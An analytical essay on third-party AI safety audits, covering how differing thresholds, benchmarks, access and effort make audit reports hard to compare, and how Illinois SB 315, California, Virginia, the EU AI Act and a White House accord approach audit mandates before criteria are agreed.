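A shared threshold makes the reports comparable even if it is set at the wrong level. If the threshold were 40%, both developers would get clean reports. Readers could correctly infer that the auditor had found no difference between the two models on this test, but either model might still be unsafe.

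Separate thresholds also give companies an incentive to weaken their own. B could earn a clean report next year by adding safeguards, or by changing "20%" to "50%" in its framework, which takes little effort. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, its competitors come under pressure to match it.

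They also show that real frameworks are harder to compare than A's and B's, because not all the thresholds are numbers on one scale. In the versions they examined, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model's help is expected to add. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 framework has no cyber threshold, although the company still tests for cyber skills.

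Developers also often don't specify whether a threshold refers to helping a novice or an expert attacker, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out. A model that an expert can use to break into a bank may be useless to a beginner, so two auditors could read the same threshold differently.

### How far corporate sustainability ratings diverge

Too few AI audits exist to measure how often auditors disagree about the same developer. The closest large body of evidence comes from finance, where several agencies rate the same companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance without agreed criteria, though they give grades rather than assurance conclusions.

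Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the scores that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' scores moved together perfectly. One agency could place a company in the top 10% while others rated it below average.

Credit ratings from different agencies, by comparison, have a correlation of 0.99. Shared criteria probably explain part of the difference. Creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the probability of default, and financial reporting standards have converged over the past century. But credit raters also eventually find out which borrowers defaulted, while ESG raters get no feedback that clear. The 0.99 figure is only an illustration. Berg and colleagues calculated it from 1990s data by converting letter grades to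 whole numbers.

#### Scope, measurement and weight

To find out why the agencies disagreed, the researchers sorted all 709 of their indicators into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and labour practices. They then split the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: the agencies cover different categories. One may consider lobbying while another ignores it.
- Measurement: the agencies cover the same category but score it differently. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
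- Weight: the agencies differ on how much each category counts towards the overall score.

"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" divides the disagreement between pairs of rating agencies into scope, measurement and weight. Scope is the disagreement from categories that only one agency covered. Measurement is the disagreement that remained in the categories both covered after their scores were recalculated with identical weights. Weight accounts for the rest. On average, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%.

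The exact split depends on the method. With a different statistical technique, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight remained a minor factor. The result also depends on what counts as the same category. Staff turnover and court cases both measure labour practices, but an assurance practitioner would call them different criteria. Some of the "measurement" disagreement may therefore come from categories that are too broad, and more specific criteria could reduce it.

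More specific criteria would not remove all disagreement, because the agencies disagreed even on simple facts. It should be easy to establish whether the same person is both chair and chief executive, but the correlation between the agencies for that category was only 0.59.

Part of the disagreement reflected a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. The researchers suggest this may happen because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, so a good general impression of a company affects every score. Some agencies also give low scores whenever a company leaves a question unanswered. AI auditors who spend months inside one developer could form general impressions in the same way, even if they all used the same criteria.

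### The same sources of divergence in AI audits

Scope, measurement and weight all have counterparts in AI audits.

| Source | Corporate ratings | AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying and another doesn't | One auditor considers only misuse, and another also considers theft of the model |
| Measurement | Staff turnover or court cases | A multiple-choice quiz on hacking or an attempt to break into a test network |
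| Weight | Climate risk or product safety counts most | Cyber risk makes up 70% or 30% of an overall grade |

Differences in weighting are the easiest to deal with. If a model scores 90 for resisting cyber misuse and 60 for resisting biological misuse, its overall grade is 81 when cyber counts for 70%, and 69 when cyber counts for 30%. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting the two results separately.

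AI audits usually have a pass mark, which ratings lack, and this adds a fourth source of divergence. The audits of Developers A and B had the same scope and measurement and no weights, and their results differed only because of the threshold. Agreeing on what to test and how to test it would therefore not have been enough to make the results comparable.

#### One benchmark, different scores

Two auditors who choose the same benchmark may still get different scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration of LiveMCPBench, which tests how well AI agents use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% of the 95 tasks, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

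This variation had two causes. The agent behaved differently each time, and the evaluator, a language model, wrote a new list of key points for each task before grading it. The criteria therefore changed between runs of the same benchmark.

This much noise could make a shared threshold unreliable. Suppose a model averages 35% on a dangerous-capability test whose scores vary by the same amount and follow a bell curve. If the threshold were 30%, about 18% of single runs would wrongly place the model below it. Averaging ten runs would reduce the chance of that error to about 0.2%.

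*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which examines how to compare the safety of models when there are no agreed right answers, also found that repeated runs helped. For safe models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. With nine runs, the difference was 0.9 points. That difference is smaller than it should be because the nine runs were among the ten, but the improvement is still large.

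#### How varied AI audits are

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews research on AI audits that examine how a model works with other software, its users or other AI systems. For example, an auditor might check whether a hospital's patient records reach a diagnostic model without errors. The researchers screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that fitted the review's scope.

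Those 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches, aimed at 33 qualities. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. A typical document covered seven qualities, and one listed 18. Technical performance, the most common quality, appeared in only 69% of the documents. Two audits picked at random would therefore probably differ in scope.

The wording of these audits also doesn't reliably show what the auditors examined. One audit claimed to assess AI systems for classifying skin cancer but measured only the accuracy of the models inside them. A reader might wrongly compare it with an audit that tested the model, the software and the doctors together.

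The count of 33 probably overstates the variety. The researchers list "fairness", "lack of bias" and "non-discrimination" separately, but some auditors may use these words to mean the same thing. Nearly two-thirds of the documents only propose an audit method, and auditors may never use some of these methods. The main searches took place in November 2024, so the review misses later attempts at standardisation. The review is still good evidence that researchers had not converged on criteria by then.

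### What shared criteria do not secure

#### Equal effort

Two auditors can apply the same criterion with very different amounts of work. Suppose the criterion is that a model must show no dangerous failures in testing, and the model fails in 2% of cases. An auditor who runs 30 independent trials has about a 55% chance of seeing no failures, while one who runs 299 has about a 0.2% chance. The developer is therefore more likely to get a clean report from the auditor who runs fewer trials.

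The standard for DNA software that Jin and colleagues studied does not prevent this, because its wording is so vague that laboratories can comply with little or no testing. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify minimum activities, the necessary intermediate steps and who is responsible for each. A standard for AI audits might require 299 trials, a list of the tools the model may use, and a named person who checks the grading.

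#### Equal access

Auditors also need to see similar evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026) uses panels of AI models to rate an AI agent's capabilities from 0 to 3, based on a file of documents, and combines the ratings into an overall level. With the same rubric, agreement on the level was high when the file stayed the same (a kappa of 0.79) but barely better than chance when the file changed (0.09).

All the raters came from one family of models, and nobody compared their ratings with those of human experts. People might notice that a file was incomplete or ask for missing documents. But the size of the drop suggests that a developer could influence its result considerably by choosing what to show, even if it had no say in the criteria.

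As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier AI could only send a model questions and read its answers, as ordinary customers do. A few could also see internal documents or the model's written reasoning. An evaluator with ordinary access might miss a problem that one with more access would find quickly, so clean reports from the two would not mean the same thing.

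#### Relevance to each system

A shared test may suit one system better than another. A test of whether an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in emails is highly relevant to an office assistant that reads its owner's inbox, but much less relevant to a chatbot that sees only what its user types. If both scored 98%, their risks would still differ, because the office assistant's 2% failure rate could expose it to theft, while the chatbot's score would have little practical meaning.

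### The case against early uniformity

Researchers who study differing criteria have made some of the strongest arguments against uniform ones. In *The Signal in the Noise* (2023), Berg, Jay and colleagues write that standardizing ESG ratings would set an imperfect measure "in stone", invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. They estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of ESG scores but still prefer competing ratings to a single official one.

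#### Gaming

A company can meet a target without achieving the target's purpose. If a regulator judged the treatment of women only by their share of management posts, a company could promote enough women to meet the target and still treat them badly. If every auditor used the same test for AI models, developers would gain more from training their models for that test.

Brundage and colleagues propose several defences. Auditors can keep their questions private and add marked data to the test, which helps reveal later whether a model has seen it. Developers can promise not to store the questions or train on them. These measures help with copied questions, but they don't stop a developer from training its model to do well on the general type of question and neglecting everything else.

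If every developer were audited with the same test, every audit would also miss the same kinds of danger. Suppose a test misses 30% of dangerous models. If three auditors apply it to the same model, they will probably all miss the same dangers. If they apply three different tests that each miss 30% independently, all three will miss a dangerous model only 2.7% of the time. This supports using several tests on each model, but not using a different test for each developer, because each model would then still be tested only once.

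#### Frozen methods

Standards bodies usually take years to revise a standard, while AI capabilities can change within months. A test written for chatbots may be nearly useless for agents that work unsupervised for days. If a law required the chatbot test, developers would have to keep paying for it, and auditors would have less time for better ones.

Uniform criteria can also entrench a bad idea. Many frameworks measure how much danger a new model adds to what existing AI already allows. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that this could gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If the criterion allowed each generation to add up to 10% to the risk of the last, the total could rise by 61% over five generations without any developer breaking it. If every developer had to use this criterion, their reports would be comparable, but none would show the cumulative increase.

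#### Poor fit across uses

An insurer may care about common, costly mistakes, a government about rare catastrophes, and a bank about leaks of customer data. Berg, Jay and colleagues argue that any single overall score imposes somebody's preferences on everyone else. Such a score also permits trade-offs that most people would reject. A company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of gay and transgender staff averages 40, and it could keep that average by treating the second group slightly better and women slightly worse.

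This is a good argument against one overall safety grade for AI. It is much weaker against a shared way of measuring each risk, since the insurer, the government and the bank could all use the same measurements and each choose which to care about.

### A common core with disclosed additions

A compromise is to share a small set of criteria and let developers and auditors add others, as long as they disclose them. Anterola and colleagues propose a version of this for thresholds. All companies would have to meet a common minimum, measured by a shared procedure, but any company could set itself a stricter threshold.

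The auditor would give two conclusions for each of developers A and B. The first would use the common threshold of 30%, which both developers breached. The second would use the developer's own threshold, which A met and B didn't. Readers could use the first conclusion to compare the developers and the second to see whether B kept its own commitment.

This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of uniformity because readers need only some shared results to compare audits. Auditors could also try a new test as an addition to the core, and the body in charge of the core could adopt it if it worked well. When a test is replaced, auditors could run the old and new versions on the same models for a year, so that readers could tell whether a change in scores came from the models or the tests.

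Combining criteria from different sources is familiar in assurance. The IAASB notes that companies often use their own criteria alongside those of a published framework when they report on sustainability, and the AICPA's pilot certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1.

For ESG ratings, Berg, Jay and colleagues instead want regulators to standardise the data companies disclose and develop common categories, while agencies remain free to judge the data as they like. Agencies could still reach different opinions, but they would work from the same facts. An equivalent rule for AI would require every developer to publish the same kinds of facts, such as which models it released, which tests it ran and how often it found serious misuse. This would be easier to agree on than a threshold, but the hospital would have to draw its own conclusions from the facts.

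Developers might still put all their effort into the core and treat the minimum as a target. B would also have a reason to drop its 20% threshold, since the stricter promise can only add an adverse conclusion to its report. Customers or insurers would have to reward stricter promises to offset this, and it is unclear whether they would.

Agreeing on the core would also be difficult. For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues want to base the common minimum on expected harm, which is the number of attacks per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the average damage of a successful attack. Suppose that without AI there would be 1,000 attacks a year with a 2% chance of success, and each successful attack would do $1 million of damage. Expected harm would be $20 million. If AI raised attacks to 1,500 and the chance of success to 3%, expected harm would be $45 million, so AI would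 have added $25 million.

Expressing thresholds as expected harm would put differently worded thresholds on one scale, but the estimates are still too rough for an auditor to use. The study's starting figure for worldwide cybercrime damage without AI is $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Two competent auditors could therefore start from figures that differed tenfold. For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to propose any number. A core set of criteria that auditors could use soon would probably have to rely on scores from named tests and leave estimates of expected harm to the people who set the thresholds.

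### What reports should disclose while criteria differ

Until auditors share a common core of criteria, they can make their reports easier to compare by disclosing more. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every report state what the audit covered, what it left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. To compare two developers, a reader also needs more specific facts.

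| What the report discloses | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The score as well as the verdict | Apply a different threshold |
| The threshold, who set it and when it last changed | See whether a pass came from a safer model or a laxer rule |
| The version of the test, the tools allowed, the number of runs and the spread of scores | Judge whether two scores measure the same thing |
| The type of attacker and the baseline assumed | Avoid comparing help for novices with help for experts |
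| The access the auditor requested and received | Judge what the auditor could have missed |
| The number of trials and days of work | Notice when one auditor did much less than another |

With these facts, the hospital could have compared A and B without any shared threshold. Both reports would have given a score of 35% on the same test, and the hospital could have applied its own limit of 30%. This works only when the developers use the same test. If A had used a quiz and B a simulated break-in, the hospital would have known from the reports that the scores weren't comparable, but it would still have had no way to compare A and B.

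Some of these details are too sensitive to publish, especially test questions about biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the developer publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair, while its board and in some cases regulators receive the full report. A regulator with full reports from several developers could make comparisons that the public can't, and publish the results.

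They also want someone to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and suggest that an oversight body have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If the second auditor often reached a different conclusion, readers would know not to rely on small differences between developers' results, even when the reports named the same criteria.

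## Laws that order AI audits before criteria are agreed

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first American law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to hire an outside auditor. The bill, SB 315, had passed the state Senate by 52 votes to five and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, but several technology trade groups opposed it, arguing that nobody had yet established how to do such an audit or what criteria to judge developers by.

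### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places the audit duty on "large frontier developers". These are developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

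A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as one, if that is later. The duty to have a frontier AI framework also starts on 1 January 2028. The Act doesn't set the period an audit must cover or a deadline for the report. An auditor could therefore examine all of 2028 and finish in 2029, or examine only a few weeks.

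The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The IAASB considers wording like "substantially complied" likely to mislead readers. One auditor might tolerate three missed tests out of 100 and another none. An auditor could reduce the problem by treating the phrase as "complied in all material respects" and stating in the report which deviations would have been material.

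The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but defines neither term. In the US, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the rules for auditing company accounts. The attestation standards are a separate set that suits this work better and includes a section on compliance with laws and contracts (AT-C 315). An auditor could reasonably count them as best practice, but another could use the federal government's auditing standards or the methods of ISO certifiers and also claim to satisfy the Act.

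The legislature added this phrase late. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May would have started audits in 2027 and required only that they be "consistent with best practices". Eight days later, a replacement *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) moved the start to 2028 and added the reference to auditing standards, along with rules on auditors' competence and financial interests.

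### The statute or the developer's own framework

Published summaries of the Act differ on what the auditor must judge the developer against. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the developer's own published framework, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations.

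Neither description matches the Act's text exactly. The Act calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. Skadden's description is too broad because the audit doesn't cover duties elsewhere in the Act, such as reporting serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and protecting whistleblowers.

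Section 10 requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a developer that breaks a commitment in its framework also breaks Section 10. The audit criteria are therefore both the statute and the framework, and one is easier to apply than the other.

| Duty in Section 10 | What the auditor would compare | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | The website and the date | Yes |
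| Describe its approach to ten listed topics, such as thresholds and the security of model weights | The framework and the list | Mostly, but one vague sentence might count as a description |
| Comply with the framework | The developer's records and its commitments | Only where the commitments are specific |
| Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Old and new versions | Yes, once somebody defines "material" |
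| Publish a transparency report no later than a model's release | Reports and release dates | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Public statements and the developer's evidence | Often not |

The last duty is the main reason NYU Stern's description is too narrow. Suppose a developer announces that its new model "does not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack". The developer's framework may contain no commitment about such announcements, but Section 10 forbids false ones. To decide whether the developer complied, the auditor would have to form some view of how dangerous the model is, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

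The auditor's task is easier because the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The auditor could ask what the developer knew at the time. If the developer's tests had shown that the model helped novices with a dangerous step, the statement would be hard to defend. If the tests had shown no such help, the auditor could accept the statement without deciding whether it was true. Auditors could still disagree about how much testing makes such a statement reasonable.

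### NetChoice's objection and the reply

The day before the House vote, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued against the audits in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). It said that there are no standards for these audits and no qualified auditors, and that nobody can measure some of the terms involved. It concluded that developers would therefore face penalties for failing to do something impossible.

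The state attorney general may seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Start-ups with revenue below $500 million have no audit duty, although NetChoice also warned about harm to start-ups. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second level would cost at least roughly $1 million. That minimum would be about 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

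#### Whether standards exist

NetChoice is right that there is no agreed list of what a frontier model must achieve to be safe. But the attestation standards already cover checking whether an organisation kept a written commitment, such as a promise that two named executives will approve every release.

NYU Stern's reply depends on this distinction. The center calls the required audit "relatively modest" because it doesn't evaluate what a model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. It also argues that the 2028 start gives developers and auditors enough time to prepare, and that the law itself will encourage them to develop standards and methods.

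The audit duty begins almost 18 months after the signing. That should be enough time for an audit firm to adapt its compliance procedures, but it is much less likely to be enough for researchers to agree on how to measure catastrophic risk. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, writes that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. It also finds little agreement on the key risks.

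#### Whether auditors exist

The Act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026), the founders of an AI assurance company support the law but write that it describes "a profession that does not exist", noting that it provides no licence, registry or disciplinary board.

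Like Brown, they find that accounting firms and specialised AI evaluators each lack part of the necessary expertise. A team of both seems feasible by 2028, and the Act allows auditors to contract with outside experts.

The statute bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a "financial interest" in the other. Malackowski and Malackowski see an obstacle in the research relationships that many evaluators have with developers, which they say the statute forbids. But the text doesn't mention research, so an evaluator that once studied a developer's model without owning shares in the company might qualify.

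The same narrow wording could allow audits by firms that aren't independent enough. The Act doesn't expressly bar a firm that helped write a developer's framework from auditing compliance with it. The independence rules in recognised auditing standards would normally exclude that firm, so it matters which standards an auditor follows.

#### Whether anyone can measure the terms

NetChoice's most persuasive example is a ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". NetChoice asked whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance would be reasonable, a question auditors could not answer consistently. However, the enacted law contains neither this ban nor the provisions on children's emotional distress that NetChoice criticised.

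With the ban removed, the Act sets no limit on risk, so auditors don't have to decide how much risk is unreasonable. But a developer could publish a framework that allows considerable danger, follow it exactly and get a clean report.

Another of NetChoice's examples did survive. The definition of "catastrophic risk" covers certain harmful acts that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". Suppose an AI agent attacks a hospital's network while an employee glances at its activity log once a day. Auditors might disagree about whether this is meaningful oversight, and therefore about whether the framework has to cover such attacks. But a developer can avoid the dispute by covering all cyberattacks by its agents, supervised or not. The vague phrase leaves the law's scope unclear in some cases, but it doesn't make the whole audit impossible.

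The NYU Stern center would address the problem of vague terms by having the audit check the developer's own commitments, which helps only if those commitments are clear. The center concedes that several developers now publish statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check. It also concedes that experts generally consider safety benchmarks contested.

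These concessions leave the Act with a weakness that the center doesn't discuss. The attorney general can penalise a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If one developer promises 12 named tests before each release and skips one, it has clearly broken its promise and may have to pay up to $1 million. If another promises "appropriate testing" and runs three tests, the attorney general will struggle to prove a breach. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to make fewer or vaguer promises.

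The Act limits this only slightly. A framework must describe how the developer approaches thresholds, safeguards and the other listed topics, and the attorney general could argue that an empty description doesn't comply. But "we set thresholds through expert discussion" is arguably a description of an approach. Developers must also publish their reasons for material changes, which could embarrass a company that deletes a strict promise but would have less effect on a company that never made one.

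Illinois can have competent compliance audits in 2028, so NetChoice's conclusion that compliance is impossible doesn't follow. Part of its argument holds, though, because whether those audits examine anything important will depend mainly on what developers choose to write.

### Whether mandates bring criteria into being

NYU Stern expects the Illinois law to act as a "catalyst" for auditing standards. NetChoice wanted the legislature either to remove the audit clause or to commission a study and delay audits until the necessary standards and auditors existed. American financial reporting and the EU's AI Act provide evidence for opposite sides.

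#### American accounts after 1933

American law required audited accounts well before anyone had codified accounting principles. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act, which President Roosevelt signed on 27 May 1933. It required companies offering securities to the public to provide a balance sheet and a profit and loss statement certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 6 June 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it require certified annual reports from listed companies.

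No official rulebook existed for those accounts. In January 1934, the American Institute of Accountants, the forerunner of the AICPA, published its correspondence with the New York Stock Exchange on the problem. The accountants had proposed that each company choose its own methods within broad limits, disclose them and apply them consistently. They suggested only five general principles, for example that a company should not count unrealised profits as income. The institute's members approved these and a sixth later that year.

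In this early arrangement, much as under the Illinois Act, the organisation being examined chose most of its own criteria, and the auditor checked whether it had kept to them. The developments that followed took decades.

| Year | Development |
|---|---|
| 1933 | The Securities Act requires certified accounts from companies that offer securities to the public |
| 1934 | The accountants' institute approves six broad principles |
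| 1938 | The SEC announces that it will presume accounts misleading if their methods lack "substantial authoritative support" |
| 1939 | The institute's committee issues the first of 51 bulletins on accounting methods |
| 1959 | The Accounting Principles Board replaces the committee |
| 1973 | The Financial Accounting Standards Board takes over |
| 2009 | The board's codification becomes the single authoritative source for companies outside government |

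The first regular series of accounting guidance began six years after the Securities Act, and the single codification came 76 years after the Act. Investors had audited accounts throughout that time, although the early accounts were harder to compare.

Auditing standards developed in a similar way. In 1941 the SEC began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards. The institute did not publish its first general statement of those standards until 1947, and its members approved it in 1948. The phrase that NetChoice considers meaningless in the Illinois Act was thus in American regulations for several years before the profession wrote down what it meant.

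The delay helped a large misstatement go undetected. In December 1938, investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins didn't exist. Its auditors had not visited the warehouses or asked the supposed customers to confirm what they owed, and customary practice did not require them to. Audits were already mandatory, but the profession made both checks normal procedure only in 1939, after the scandal had shown how little auditors were checking.

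The history supports NYU Stern's point that a legislature doesn't have to wait for a complete set of criteria. It is weaker evidence that a mandate is enough to produce them, for three reasons.

Accountants had much more to build on in 1933 than AI auditors have now. Merchants had used double-entry bookkeeping for centuries, New York had licensed public accountants since 1896, and many large companies already hired auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski write that the securities laws "built a profession", but the profession already existed, and the laws mainly increased its work and responsibility. Accountants in 1934 disagreed about how to value a factory, but they agreed that it could be valued.

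Congress also gave a regulator power over the criteria by letting it prescribe accounting methods under the Securities Act. The SEC mostly left this job to accountants, who knew it could take the job back. The Illinois Act gives no agency comparable power to decide what a framework must contain.

Investors eventually learn something about whether accounts were right, when companies run out of cash or fail to pay their debts. Standard-setters can study these failures and change the rules. Auditors of catastrophic risk will get far less feedback, because a developer might go years without a catastrophe even if its safeguards are poor.

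Malackowski and Malackowski describe a sequence that "never varies", in which somebody finds a way to measure a new technology before a profession forms around the measurement. In one of their other examples, the Chicago Board of Trade defined grades of grain, and inspectors could then assign a load to a grade. If they are right, Illinois has started with the profession instead of the measurement.

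#### The EU's late standards

The EU tried to have criteria ready before the main duties in its AI Act began. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or banks use to assess borrowers. For instance, a system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission requests from recognised standards bodies, are supposed to supply the detail. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In May 2023, before the law was final, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft to reach public consultation, on quality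 management, did so in October 2025.

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, but no later than fixed final dates. The European Parliament and the member states kept the final dates but dropped the condition that tied the start to the availability of standards.

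| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

This duty differs from the one in Illinois. Most companies with systems for the listed uses may check their own compliance. Outside assessment matters more for products and for some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. A company with one of these identification systems must use an outside body if it hasn't fully applied harmonised standards, so late standards would have increased the demand for assessors while leaving them fewer standards to assess against.

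The EU's experience suggests that a legal mandate doesn't ensure standards will be ready on time. EU law named who should write the detailed standards, gave them a deadline and created strong commercial demand for the result, but the standards still came late. Illinois has neither named anyone to write criteria nor set a deadline for them. The EU needed more than the three years it had originally allowed between requesting the standards and the start of the legal duties, so Illinois shouldn't expect agreed criteria within 18 months.

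But the delay doesn't show that mandates fail to produce criteria. Without the AI Act, the committees would have had no request to work on and companies would have had less reason to send experts. The EU's audits of online platforms are also weak evidence that criteria can come later. The Commission issued its guidelines on protecting minors after the first round, but it might have written them without the audits.

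If companies' duties begin only when standards are finished, some of the companies that help write those standards benefit from delay. NetChoice's proposal to delay audits until a study finds the foundations in place would create a similar incentive, because developers could help postpone the audits by not sharing their methods. The EU's fixed dates avoid this problem, but the duties may begin before the standards are complete.

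### Other routes in the United States

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, with an audit requirement, but dropped the requirement after months of negotiation. NYU Stern reports that the industry had a strong influence on the negotiations. California, Virginia and the White House have each started with measures other than a mandatory audit.

| Route | Does it order audits of frontier developers? | Who would write the criteria |
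|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | The legislature for the general duties, and each developer for its framework |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, they regulate the auditors | The legislature, through the laws that auditors check; working groups would write standards for the auditors |
| Virginia, HB 797 | No | Nobody yet |
| White House accord | It asks for them, but signing was voluntary | In practice each developer, unless a federal body steps in |
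| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | It covers uses of AI rather than frontier developers, and orders outside checks for some | The EU's legislators for the requirements, and CEN and CENELEC for the detail |

#### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing bills on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not carry out "covered AI audits".

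SB 813's criteria are for choosing which organisations may become official verifiers, not for judging which models are safe. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI laws, explains that a state agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for the verifiers. These are closer to auditing standards than to criteria for judging a model's safety.

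Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The criteria for these audits would therefore come from the law that the developer must obey. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and auditing compliance with that requirement would raise the same difficulty with vague commitments as in Illinois.

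California's new AI laws prepare a supply of auditors but do not by themselves require developers to hire one. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could give readers the impression that they do. StateScoop's headline, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), is more precise.

California's registry addresses NetChoice's complaint that nobody certifies auditors. Registration could let California exclude incompetent firms, which Illinois can't easily do, but it wouldn't make two registered auditors agree on whether a framework's safeguards are "adequate". The Illinois audits also start a year before the registry has to exist, so the first auditors will develop their practices without it.

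The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, opposed the California bills, arguing that the state would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. A developer might indeed need one audit method in California and another in Illinois. States could reduce this risk by accepting each other's auditors and reports. The Illinois Act allows a limited form of such recognition, in which the state can accept compliance with a federal law whose audit requirements are equivalent or stricter.

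#### Virginia

Virginia's HB 797 is the most cautious of the three state laws. According to the Transparency Coalition, it directs a legislative commission on technology to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. If the process works as intended, legislators should have a bill to consider in early 2027.

NetChoice suggested a study of this kind for Illinois. Such a study could keep a state from ordering audits that nobody can perform, and Virginia could learn from the preparations in Illinois. But as the Transparency Coalition describes it, the study concerns who may audit, so legislators could adopt every recommendation and still have no criteria for the newly licensed auditors to use.

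#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026) was less impressed in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarising part of the terms as "police yourselves".

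Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord calls for outside assessments without defining who may do them, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a large team with full access for six months, while the other might get a one-week assessment from the consultant who designed its controls.

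Desai wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may assess would probably bring it business. The criticism is still sound, and the Illinois Act at least partly addresses it by requiring competence, forbidding financial interests, and prohibiting fees that depend on the result.

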